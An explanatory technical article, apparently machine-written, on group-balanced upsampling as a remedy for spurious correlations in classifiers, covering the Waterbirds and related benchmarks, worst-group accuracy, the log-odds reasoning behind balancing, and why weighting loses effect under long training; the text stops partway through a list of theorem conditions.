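# Group-balanced upsampling against spurious correlations: how it works and when it restores robustness

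## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and training favours any property that helps predict the label, which can include one that accompanies the label in the training data without determining it. This is called a spurious correlation, and a classifier that relies on one fails on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites the example of chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and then did badly in new hospitals. Group-balanced upsampling is a simple remedy that increases how often training draws the rare examples that go against the correlation.

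### The Waterbirds case

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. The 4,795 training pictures consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

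In Waterbirds, the background is the *spurious attribute* because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the *core feature*, the part of the input that is relevant to the label whatever the background. A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A *minority group* is one that makes up a small share of its class. Waterbirds has two, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and in both, predicting from the background gives the wrong label. Group labels are used only for training and evaluation, and the classifier never receives them as input.

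Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on the data as they come. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction for an example gets worse. With $n$ training examples, the average splits into one term for each group:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_{g}\hat p_g\,L_g(f)$$

Here $\hat p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training set and $L_g(f)$ is the average loss within that group. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so their average loss gets 1.2% of the weight.

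Average accuracy has the same blind spot. Take a rule that ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background. It is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95.0%, and wrong on every single picture in the two minority groups. *Worst-group accuracy* exposes such a rule. It is the accuracy on each group taken separately, and then the lowest of these figures:

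$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Some papers instead report the highest error rate over all groups, which is one minus the worst-group accuracy.

Real networks do better than the background rule, but their worst-group accuracy is still far below their average accuracy. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% average accuracy on the Waterbirds test pictures and 60.0% on the worst group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reported a similar worst-group figure, 57.3%, from a single run. The average can stay high because a network that misclassifies 40% of a group with 1.2% of the weight loses only about half a point of average accuracy.

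Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Predicting the bird from the background alone would therefore be right for exactly half of the test images. Sagawa and colleagues instead weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so their 97.3% is the average accuracy for data with the training set's proportions.

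A model *interpolates* its training data when it classifies every training example correctly, which a sufficiently large network can do. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way nearly did this. Their training accuracy was at least 99.9% even on the worst group, so their failures appeared only on new examples.

The few counterexamples in the training set raise worst-group accuracy considerably. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* also covers a harsher version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird is on land and every training waterbird is on water. The bird and the background then predict the label equally well in training, and the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 73.1% on the standard version to 34.3%. Resampling could not have helped, because the minority groups had no examples to upsample.

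### The four standard benchmarks

Most research on the problem uses Waterbirds and three larger datasets: CelebA (celebrity portraits), CivilComments (comments from online forums) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs). The training counts below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples in each group |
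|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | Landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on land 56; waterbird on water 1,057 |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | Non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | Non-toxic without mention 148,186; non-toxic with mention 90,337; toxic without mention 12,731; toxic with mention 17,784 |
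| MultiNLI | Second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction without negation 57,498, with negation 11,158; entailment without 67,376, with 1,521; neither without 66,630, with 1,992 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which did much to make balancing a standard baseline, gives the same counts under the wrong names. Its table of group sizes for Waterbirds swaps landbirds with waterbirds and land with water, so the 3,498 landbirds on land are listed as waterbirds on water. A reader who relies on these names will think that waterbirds are the larger class.

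The four datasets are unbalanced in different ways. In Waterbirds, the background strongly predicts the label, since 98.4% of the training pictures with a land background show a landbird and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. The link between gender and hair color in CelebA is weaker. There, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the more likely label for both, although being male is strong evidence against "blond". In CivilComments, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Its main imbalance is between the classes, with almost eight non-toxic comments for each toxic one, while the two toxic groups differ in size by a factor of only 1.4. In MultiNLI, the three classes are equally large, but entailments without a negation word outnumber those with one by 44 to 1.

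MultiNLI also shows that attribute and label can agree in a minority group. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences, and 76.1% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. Yet most contradictions contain no negation word, so contradictions with negation are a minority group within their class even though the attribute correctly predicts their label. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that a minority group usually, but not always, has the lowest test accuracy.

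CivilComments has two versions. The one in the table merges eight identity labels (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion) into a single yes-or-no attribute. Other papers keep the identities separate, which gives more groups and a different worst group. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Small groups also make accuracy measurements noisy. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so one more error lowers the accuracy on that group by over half a percentage point. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error from the choice of test portraits alone is about 2.7 points. A difference of two or three points between methods on CelebA is therefore weak evidence by itself that one is better.

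Waterbirds also has wrong labels. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), who proposed a training method called *MaskTune*, found landbirds labelled "waterbird", which they traced to similar species names, and background photographs that already had birds in them. Some of the errors persist. The species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water species, although all three are landbirds. The probable cause is a careless text search, since all three names contain the letters "tern" and Sagawa and colleagues counted terns and other seabirds as waterbirds. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would lose accuracy on the mislabelled pictures.

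It is hard to say how much the label errors matter. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained 80.8% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training on their corrected version and compared it with the 60% in the original Waterbirds paper, but they did not repeat ordinary training on the uncorrected pictures under their own settings. Idrissi and colleagues had already reached 85.5% with the uncorrected labels by carefully tuning ordinary training, so training settings alone can change the figure by more than the supposed effect of the correction. Most of the literature, including LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues, keeps the uncorrected labels.

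It is also unclear whether all four datasets measure the same thing. Bell and colleagues compared two models on the worst group of each benchmark, one trained normally and one trained with a loss that gave small groups more weight. Their score was the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels. A high score means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and CivilComments 1.00, but MultiNLI scored −0.15, meaning the weighted model did slightly worse on the group it was supposed to help. Bell and colleagues also expected benchmarks with similar scores to rank methods similarly, but MultiNLI did not fit this pattern. A method's success or failure on MultiNLI alone is therefore weak evidence about spurious correlations in general.

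### What the methods are called

Three common methods give small groups or classes more influence. *Upsampling* keeps all the data but draws examples from the small ones more often, with replacement. *Loss weighting* draws examples at their original frequencies but gives more weight to the loss on the small ones. *Subsetting* discards data once, before training, so that all groups or classes are the same size as the smallest.

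Papers use these names differently, and "reweighting" is the most misleading. Idrissi and colleagues use it to mean changing the probability of drawing each example, which is upsampling. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean multiplying each example's loss by $1/\hat p_g$, which is loss weighting. The "reweighting" results in these two papers therefore come from different methods.

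| Method | Other names |
|---|---|
| Upsampling | "Reweighting" in Idrissi and colleagues; "oversampling" in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) |
| Loss weighting | "Reweighting" in Sagawa and colleagues (2020); "upweighting" in LaBonte and colleagues |
| Subsetting | "Subsampling" in Idrissi and colleagues; "downsampling" in some other papers |

Upsampling and loss weighting are easy to confuse because they have the same objective in expectation. On Waterbirds, both give an image of a waterbird on land about 62 times the influence of an image of a landbird on land. Upsampling draws the waterbird image about 62 times as often, while loss weighting gives its loss about 62 times the weight.

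A method's name also doesn't specify what it balances. *Group balancing* weights all groups equally, so each of the four groups in Waterbirds makes up a quarter of the draws. *Within-class balancing* splits each class evenly between the backgrounds but leaves the classes at 76.8% landbirds and 23.2% waterbirds. *Class balancing* doesn't require knowing the spurious attribute. It raises waterbirds to half of all draws, but 95% of them still appear on water, and waterbirds on land rise only from 1.2% to 2.5% of the total.

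## How equal sampling removes the reason to use the spurious attribute

A network learns from mini-batches, which are small sets of examples (often a few dozen). Each training step adjusts the network to lower the average loss on one mini-batch. Ordinary training goes through the dataset in random order, so each example comes up once per pass. Upsampling changes only how examples are drawn.

### The sampling procedure

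Full group balancing takes two steps for each draw:

1. Pick one of the groups, all with equal probability.
2. Pick one of the training examples in that group, all with equal probability, and leave it available for later draws.

Within-class balancing takes three:

1. Pick a label with the frequency it has in the training data.
2. Pick a value of the spurious attribute, all with equal probability.
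3. Pick one of the examples with that label and that value, again leaving it available for later draws.

One pass over Waterbirds still takes 4,795 draws. Group balancing takes about 1,199 of them from each of the four groups, so the 56 waterbirds on land together are drawn about as often as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Within-class balancing keeps the class totals of the training set, about 3,682 draws for landbirds and 1,113 for waterbirds, and splits each total evenly between the backgrounds. The table shows the average number of times each rule draws a single picture in one pass.

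| Group | Pictures | Ordinary training | Group balancing | Within-class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 1 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1 | 21.4 | 9.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.53 |

In both classes, 5% of the birds are on the unusual background. Within-class balancing raises that share to 50% by drawing these birds about ten times as often. Group balancing also makes the classes equal, which roughly doubles the draws for waterbirds and cuts those for landbirds by a third.

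In practice, a program can combine the steps into one probability per example. For an example in group $g$ and class $y$, with $n_g$ and $n_y$ examples out of $n$, these are

$$q_{\text{group}}=\frac{1}{4\,n_g},\qquad q_{\text{within}}=\frac{n_y}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}.$$

The balance holds only on average, since each draw is random. LaBonte and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in mini-batches of 32. An ordinary mini-batch of that size contains any waterbirds on land less than a third of the time, while a group-balanced one contains eight on average, give or take two or three. Group balancing misses about 71% of the more common landbirds on land in a single pass, but only about 3% over ten passes.

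A third rule also appears in the literature. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, gave each example the weight

$$u(y,a)=\frac{\Pr(y)\Pr(a)}{\Pr(y,a)},$$

where $a$ is the value of the spurious attribute. This is the share the group would have if label and attribute were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. The rule preserves the overall shares of both labels and both backgrounds. On Waterbirds, it gives a waterbird on land a weight of 14.7 and turns waterbirds on water into the smallest group, with 6% of the total weight. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use this formula as their general definition of balanced data and treat equal group sizes as one way to achieve it. Strictly, the formula gives equal groups only if the labels and the attribute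 values were equally common to begin with.

All three rules make the label and the attribute independent, so knowing the background no longer changes the odds that the bird is a waterbird. Puli (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, calls a distribution with this property nuisance-randomized.

### What the attribute is worth before and after balancing

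Consider an ideal classifier that knows exactly how often each label occurs with each kind of picture. It has two cues, the appearance of the bird, $c$, and the background, $a$. Suppose that they are independent given the label, meaning that among waterbirds the appearance of the bird has nothing to do with the background, and likewise among landbirds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label is then proportional to $\Pr(y)\Pr(c\mid y)\Pr(a\mid y)$. Dividing the expression for waterbirds (W) by the one for landbirds (L) and taking logarithms gives

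$$\log\frac{\Pr(W\mid c,a)}{\Pr(L\mid c,a)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\Pr(W)}{\Pr(L)}}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\Pr(c\mid W)}{\Pr(c\mid L)}}_{\text{core feature}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\Pr(a\mid W)}{\Pr(a\mid L)}}_{\text{spurious attribute}}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of "waterbird", so the best answer is "waterbird" if the sum is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves an equivalent formula, which adds the log-odds given each cue alone and subtracts the prior term once because the addition counts it twice.

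Suppose two classes are equally common, the background matches the label in 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, and a bird cue gives the right answer 80% of the time. The background contributes $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ to the log-odds for or against a class, and the bird cue contributes $\log(0.80/0.20)=1.39$. When they disagree, the background outweighs the bird cue by 1.56, which gives the class it indicates a probability of 83%. The ideal classifier therefore follows the background in every conflict, and the bird cue affects only its confidence. The shares of the four possible cases show that this policy is correct for the training data.

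| Case | Share before balancing | Share after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 76% | 40% |
| Only the background right | 19% | 10% |
| Only the bird cue right | 4% | 40% |
| Both cues wrong | 1% | 10% |

After balancing, each background is equally common in both classes, so the attribute's term is $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$. The bird cue's term is still 1.39, because sampling at random within each group doesn't change what the birds in it look like. The ideal classifier therefore always follows the bird cue. In this example, it would do so whenever the background matched the label in fewer than 80% of the draws, so exact balance isn't needed. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found many unbalanced mixtures that do about as well as equal groups in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*.

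The balancing rules remove different terms from the formula. Within-class balancing sets the attribute's term to zero but keeps the prior, which on Waterbirds is $\log(1113/3682)=-1.20$. A bird cue that contributes 1.39 just outweighs the prior. A cue that was right only 75% of the time would contribute 1.10, too little to outweigh it, so the best policy would label every picture "landbird" and have zero accuracy on both waterbird groups. Full group balancing sets both terms to zero. Class balancing removes the prior but leaves the attribute's term at 2.94, since it doesn't change how often each background occurs within a class.

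Real networks rarely score zero on the minority groups, partly because real evidence comes in degrees. Pan and colleagues model each cue as a measurement that follows a bell curve. The bird cue is centred on opposite values for waterbirds and landbirds, and the background cue on opposite values for water and land. If the bird cue is modelled this way and is still right 80% of the time by itself, a very clear bird can outweigh the background, but an unclear one can't. Ordinary training would then ideally give 18% accuracy on the minority groups and 99.5% on the majority groups. Balancing would give 80% on all of them.

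Small networks follow the ideal policy closely when the cues are simple. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes an artificial task with a stable cue that matches the label 75% of the time and an unstable cue that matches it 95% of the time in one training set and 70% in another. With the two sets combined, the unstable cue predicts the label better. On test data where the unstable cue matched the label only 10% of the time, an ordinarily trained three-layer network was 9.9% accurate, almost exactly what it would get from that cue alone. A method designed to use only stable cues reached 74.9%.

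The argument extends beyond two simple cues. Makar and colleagues consider any input in which the label affects only one part, the core feature, and a classifier could in principle recover that part. They prove that once label and attribute are independent, the best classifier uses only the core feature. They also prove that its average loss stays the same however strongly the attribute is correlated with the label in new data, as long as the class proportions don't change. In the example above, a classifier that follows the bird cue is right 80% of the time on any mixture of backgrounds.

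Schrouff and colleagues tested this prediction on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and a band of red or blue noise at the top of each image was correlated with the answer. Worst-group accuracy was 38.0% after training on the correlated images and 83.6% after training on balanced images. The researchers also tried to recover the type of noise from the network's internal representation. They succeeded 99.6% of the time after training on the correlated images, but only 48.6%, about chance, after training on the balanced ones. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though the task was built to meet the conditions of the theory.

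### When the core feature would be enough

The log-odds argument applies to real networks because they identify bird species imperfectly, especially early in training. In Waterbirds, the species determines the label, so a classifier that could identify every species would have a core term too large for the background to outweigh, and ordinary training would be enough. Makar and colleagues describe it as common for a robust classifier to be able, in principle, to do as well as any other, while in practice networks learn a shortcut instead.

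An artificial example from Idrissi and colleagues shows that how quickly a feature is learned can matter as much as how reliably it predicts the label. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. A core feature has the same sign as the label in all but about one in a hundred billion examples. A spurious feature has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples, a correlation of 0.8, but its values are four times as large as the core feature's. Another 1,200 features are pure noise. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied mainly on the spurious feature and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions.

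The first training step helps to explain this result. Suppose that a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and uses the logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes. The first change to each weight is then proportional to the average product of label and feature:

$$\Delta w_j\propto\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_{ij}.$$

The average product with the label is about $4\times 0.8=3.2$ for the spurious feature and about 1 for the core feature. Since the values of the spurious feature are also four times as large, its contribution to the prediction initially grows about 13 times as fast. In balanced data, the examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label cancel those in which it disagrees, so its average product is zero, while that of the core feature is still 1. Balancing therefore removes both the spurious feature's faster initial growth and the statistical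 reason for using it. Idrissi and colleagues found that both subsetting and upsampling led to a classifier that used the core feature, although upsampling did so only if they stopped training at the right time.

### The price in average accuracy

A classifier that ignores the attribute gives up information that was useful on most of the training data. In the example with a 95% background and an 80% bird cue, balancing has the following effect on the ideal classifier:

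| Accuracy on | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority groups | 100% | 80% |
| Minority groups | 0% | 80% |
| Original mixture | 95% | 80% |
| Equal mixture of groups | 50% | 80% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. If a share $m$ of future examples goes against the correlation, a classifier that follows the background is right in $1-m$ of cases, and one that follows the bird cue is right in 80%. Balancing therefore improves average accuracy only if $m$ exceeds 20%, four times the 5% share in the training data. Below that level, balancing is justified only if accuracy on the minority groups matters in itself or the correlation may change.

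The drop in accuracy is usually much smaller on real data, because networks can recognise birds or hair correctly far more than 80% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group-balanced sampling and chose each method's training settings by its accuracy on held-out data.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, balanced | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, balanced |
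|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, average accuracy fell by about two points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 24 and 36 points, respectively. On MultiNLI, average accuracy fell by a similar amount, but worst-group accuracy did not improve. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that training on MultiNLI had overemphasised the rare group, to the detriment of the others.

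*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* reports a single run in which rebalancing Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 23.5 points, to 80.8%, and lowered accuracy on each majority group by one to two points. The rebalancing used estimated groups instead of the true ones.

Relearning how the attribute relates to the label in new data can sometimes avoid the loss. In the artificial task from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the unstable cue matched the label in only 10% of the test examples, so a classifier that predicted the opposite of the cue would have been right 90% of the time. The paper's method used predictions from the stable cue to relearn how the unstable cue related to the label, without any test labels, and reached 89.2% accuracy. This method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, whereas a balanced classifier can be used there immediately.

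### Why upsampling, loss weighting and subsetting have the same ideal solution

Let there be $G$ groups, with shares $\hat p_g$ and average losses $L_g(f)$ as before. Group-balanced upsampling picks each group with probability $1/G$, so the expected loss of a single draw is

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{G}\,L_g(f).$$

Loss weighting draws from group $g$ with its original probability $\hat p_g$ and multiplies the loss by $1/(G\hat p_g)$. The shares cancel:

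$$\sum_g \hat p_g\cdot\frac{1}{G\,\hat p_g}\,L_g(f)=\sum_g\frac{1}{G}\,L_g(f).$$

On Waterbirds, these weights are the numbers in the table of draws for group balancing, so a waterbird on land has a weight of 21.4. Subsetting keeps the same number of examples from each group and averages their losses. For a fixed model, the expected value of this average over random subsets is the same sum. But each Waterbirds subset contains only 224 pictures, and the model that fits them best may differ greatly from the one that fits the full data best. This difference disappears only as the smallest group grows without limit.

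Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove that subsetting and loss weighting have the same best model when data are unlimited. Hill and colleagues note that loss weighting and upsampling of classes are equivalent in expectation, and the same holds for groups by the cancellation above. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that all three methods should share one solution, but in their experiments with balanced classes, subsetting behaved very differently from the other two. They suggest that networks may overfit the examples that upsampling repeats.

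Stromberg and colleagues also show that, in a simplified case, balancing never lowers worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training. The result applies to a linear classifier trained with squared loss on groups of the same symmetric shape. It assumes classes of equal size, equally small minority groups, and core and spurious differences that don't overlap.

The shared objective can also be stated in terms of errors. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, define the *balanced group error* as the average of the error rates of all groups, and they prove that the classifier that minimizes it divides each group's probability by that group's share of the data. Suppose a bird looks like a landbird but the background is water, and the odds in the original data are 19 to 4 that it is a waterbird on water rather than a landbird on water. Waterbirds on water are 19 times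 as common as landbirds on water in the example, so dividing by the group shares changes the odds to 1 to 4, and "landbird" becomes the better answer.

A low average error across groups doesn't guarantee a low error in each group. With four groups, an average of 5% could mean a 20% error rate in one group and none in the others. Balancing achieves the best worst-group accuracy in the two-cue example because the groups there are equally difficult. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, some choice of group weights minimises the worst group's loss, but these weights need not be equal. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them.

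### What the argument assumes

The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- **Unlimited data.** A quarter of the group-balanced loss on Waterbirds comes from 56 pictures. If losses vary equally within all groups, the balanced average is only as precise as a plain average over about 650 pictures, or about 910 for within-class balancing. Makar and colleagues point out that weighting removes the dependence on the attribute in the limit but makes estimates noisy, and they added a penalty on the network's representation to reduce the noise.
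- **No memorisation.** The weights matter because the model has to trade one group's loss against another's. A network that interpolates has almost no loss left in any group, so the weights have little left to change.
- **Correct group labels.** The sampler can balance only the groups it has on record. Stromberg and colleagues show that in their simplified case the benefit shrinks as errors in the attribute labels increase, and vanishes when half of them are wrong.
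- **Independent cues within each class.** Waterbirds comes close to this by construction, since Sagawa and colleagues assigned backgrounds according to the class of the bird. Natural photographs offer no such assurance, and in one of Schrouff and colleagues' tests, where a single feature depended on both label and attribute, worst-group accuracy was zero even after balancing.

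## Why the effect can fade when training runs to completion

Once a network fits all 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures, there is almost no loss left for balancing to reweight. Its accuracy on new pictures of waterbirds on land then depends on whether it fit the 56 in the training set by recognising the birds or by memorising the pictures.

### Class weights lose their influence

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the number of test images the network labelled "dog" depended strongly on these weights. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, it had no clear relation to them. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% for all the weights.

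The networks also largely agreed on individual images. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote among the nine. On average, 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points, agreement was 78%. Majority votes are steadier than single networks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the weighting mattered more than chance differences between runs.

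The weights' influence took a long time to disappear. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions settled only after more than 100. In all the experiments, models trained with different weights began to converge long after reaching perfect training accuracy.

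Two variations help identify the cause. When Byrd and Lipton deleted examples of one class instead of weighting the loss, the networks continued to favour the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. When they gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, the weights still had little effect by the end of training. A classifier that correctly told cats from dogs would get those labels wrong, but the network could memorise them. The fading therefore depends on whether the network can fit the training set, not on whether the task itself is free of errors.

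These experiments weighted whole classes and involved no spurious attribute or upsampling, but the theory that motivated them covers any method that repeats or reweights training examples.

### The limit of long training

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts the sign of the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. With labels $y=\pm1$, the *margin* of an example is $m=y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is about $e^{-m}$ for large margins.

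Suppose that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, in which case the data are *separable*. Doubling $w$ then doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite $w$ is best. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, makes $w$ grow forever. Only its direction affects the answers, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction tends to the max-margin classifier. That classifier is the solution of

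$$\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every example } i.$$

This happens because each example contributes to the gradient with respect to $w$ roughly in proportion to $e^{-m_i}$. As all the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. These examples, the *support vectors*, alone determine the final direction of $w$.

The training set enters this problem only as a list of constraints, so duplicating an example just repeats a constraint already on the list. Weighting the loss does no better. Multiplying an example's loss by $k$ changes its influence on training as much as reducing its margin by $\log k$ would, since $k\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log k)}$. Group balancing gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which is equivalent to reducing its margin by 4.1. That reduction is large when margins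 are around 1 but trivial when they are in the hundreds. Subsetting is different because deleting an example can remove a constraint.

A four-point example from Soudry and colleagues shows how slowly this happens. One class has points at $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the other has their mirror images at $(-0.5,-1.5)$ and $(-1.5,-0.5)$. By symmetry, the max-margin classifier gives both features the same weight. If the training set contains 19 copies each of $(0.5,1.5)$ and its mirror image, which is about the ratio that within-class balancing gives minority examples on Waterbirds, the max-margin constraints stay the same. But the first training step points 24° away from the max-margin direction, towards the copied points. The table shows this tilt as the weights grow, for the loss $e^{-m}$, very small steps and weights that start at zero.

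| Sum of the two weights | Typical loss on one point | Tilt towards the copied points |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 24° |
| 5 | 0.007 | 20° |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 15° |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 8° |
| 100 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 2° |

The tangent of the tilt eventually equals $\log 19$ divided by the sum of the weights. The copies therefore lose all their influence in the limit, but training takes about 22,000 times as many steps to get from the third row to the fourth as it does to reach the third.

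Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general result for any fixed weights between $1/M$ and $M$. After $t$ steps on separable data, the distance from the max-margin direction is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log n+D(p^*\,\|\,v)+M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin for model weights of unit length, and $v$ contains the example weights, normalized to sum to one. The term $D(p^*\,\|\,v)$ measures how much $v$ differs from $p^*$, which gives each example's share of the max-margin solution. The example weights appear only in the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not which solution it reaches. If the data are not separable, the example weights still affect the final solution.

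Xu and colleagues also extended the result to neural networks that have no bias terms and that separate the training data at some point. They penalized the size of the network's weights and showed that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin adjusted for that size tends to the same maximum whatever the example weights are. This is less conclusive than the linear theorem because, as Soudry and colleagues point out, many different nonlinear networks can share the largest margin, so the margin does not determine which one training will reach.

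### Why the limit can favour the spurious attribute

The theory so far explains why balancing stops mattering, but not why the classifier that remains should rely on the background. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues traced this to the cost of memorising examples. They analysed a linear classifier with three kinds of input:

- **A core feature**, equal to the label plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$.
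- **A spurious feature**, equal to the attribute ($+1$ or $-1$) plus random noise with a much smaller variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$.
- **$N$ noise features**, which are unrelated to either. Their squares add up to about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ for each example.

If $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise features of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorise an example by adding weight along its noise, which changes the prediction on that example alone. Memorising does not improve predictions on new examples, and each memorised example adds to $\|w\|^2$, which the max-margin classifier minimises.

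Consider a classifier that uses the spurious feature and ignores the core feature. It fits the majority groups at once and has to memorise only the minority. Sagawa and colleagues proved that such a classifier can fit all the data with

$$\|w\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and the $\gamma$'s are constants. A classifier that uses only the core feature treats all groups alike, but noise makes that feature misleading for a fixed share of the examples in each of them. It has to memorise this share of the whole training set, so

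$$\|w\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

When the core variance is 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in 16% of cases. In a training set of 1,000 examples with a 5% minority, the classifier that uses the attribute memorises 50 examples, while the one that uses the core feature memorises at least 159. With equal groups, the numbers are 500 and 159, so using the core feature now requires memorising fewer examples.

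These counts slightly understate the weight norm needed to use the attribute, because memorising a minority example also means overcoming a spurious feature that points the wrong way. If the spurious feature has no noise and a share $p$ of the examples is in the majority groups, using the attribute requires a squared weight norm of at least $4p(1-p)$, in units of $n/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Using the core feature requires at least about 0.46 for any $p$. If the classifier could use only one of the two, the attribute would require the smaller norm once the majority share exceeded about 87%, but the max-margin classifier can also mix them.

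This comparison doesn't depend on loss weights or on how often examples are repeated, so memorising a waterbird on land is equally difficult whether training draws it once per epoch or 21 times.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the max-margin classifier is certain to do badly:

- The majority groups make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples.
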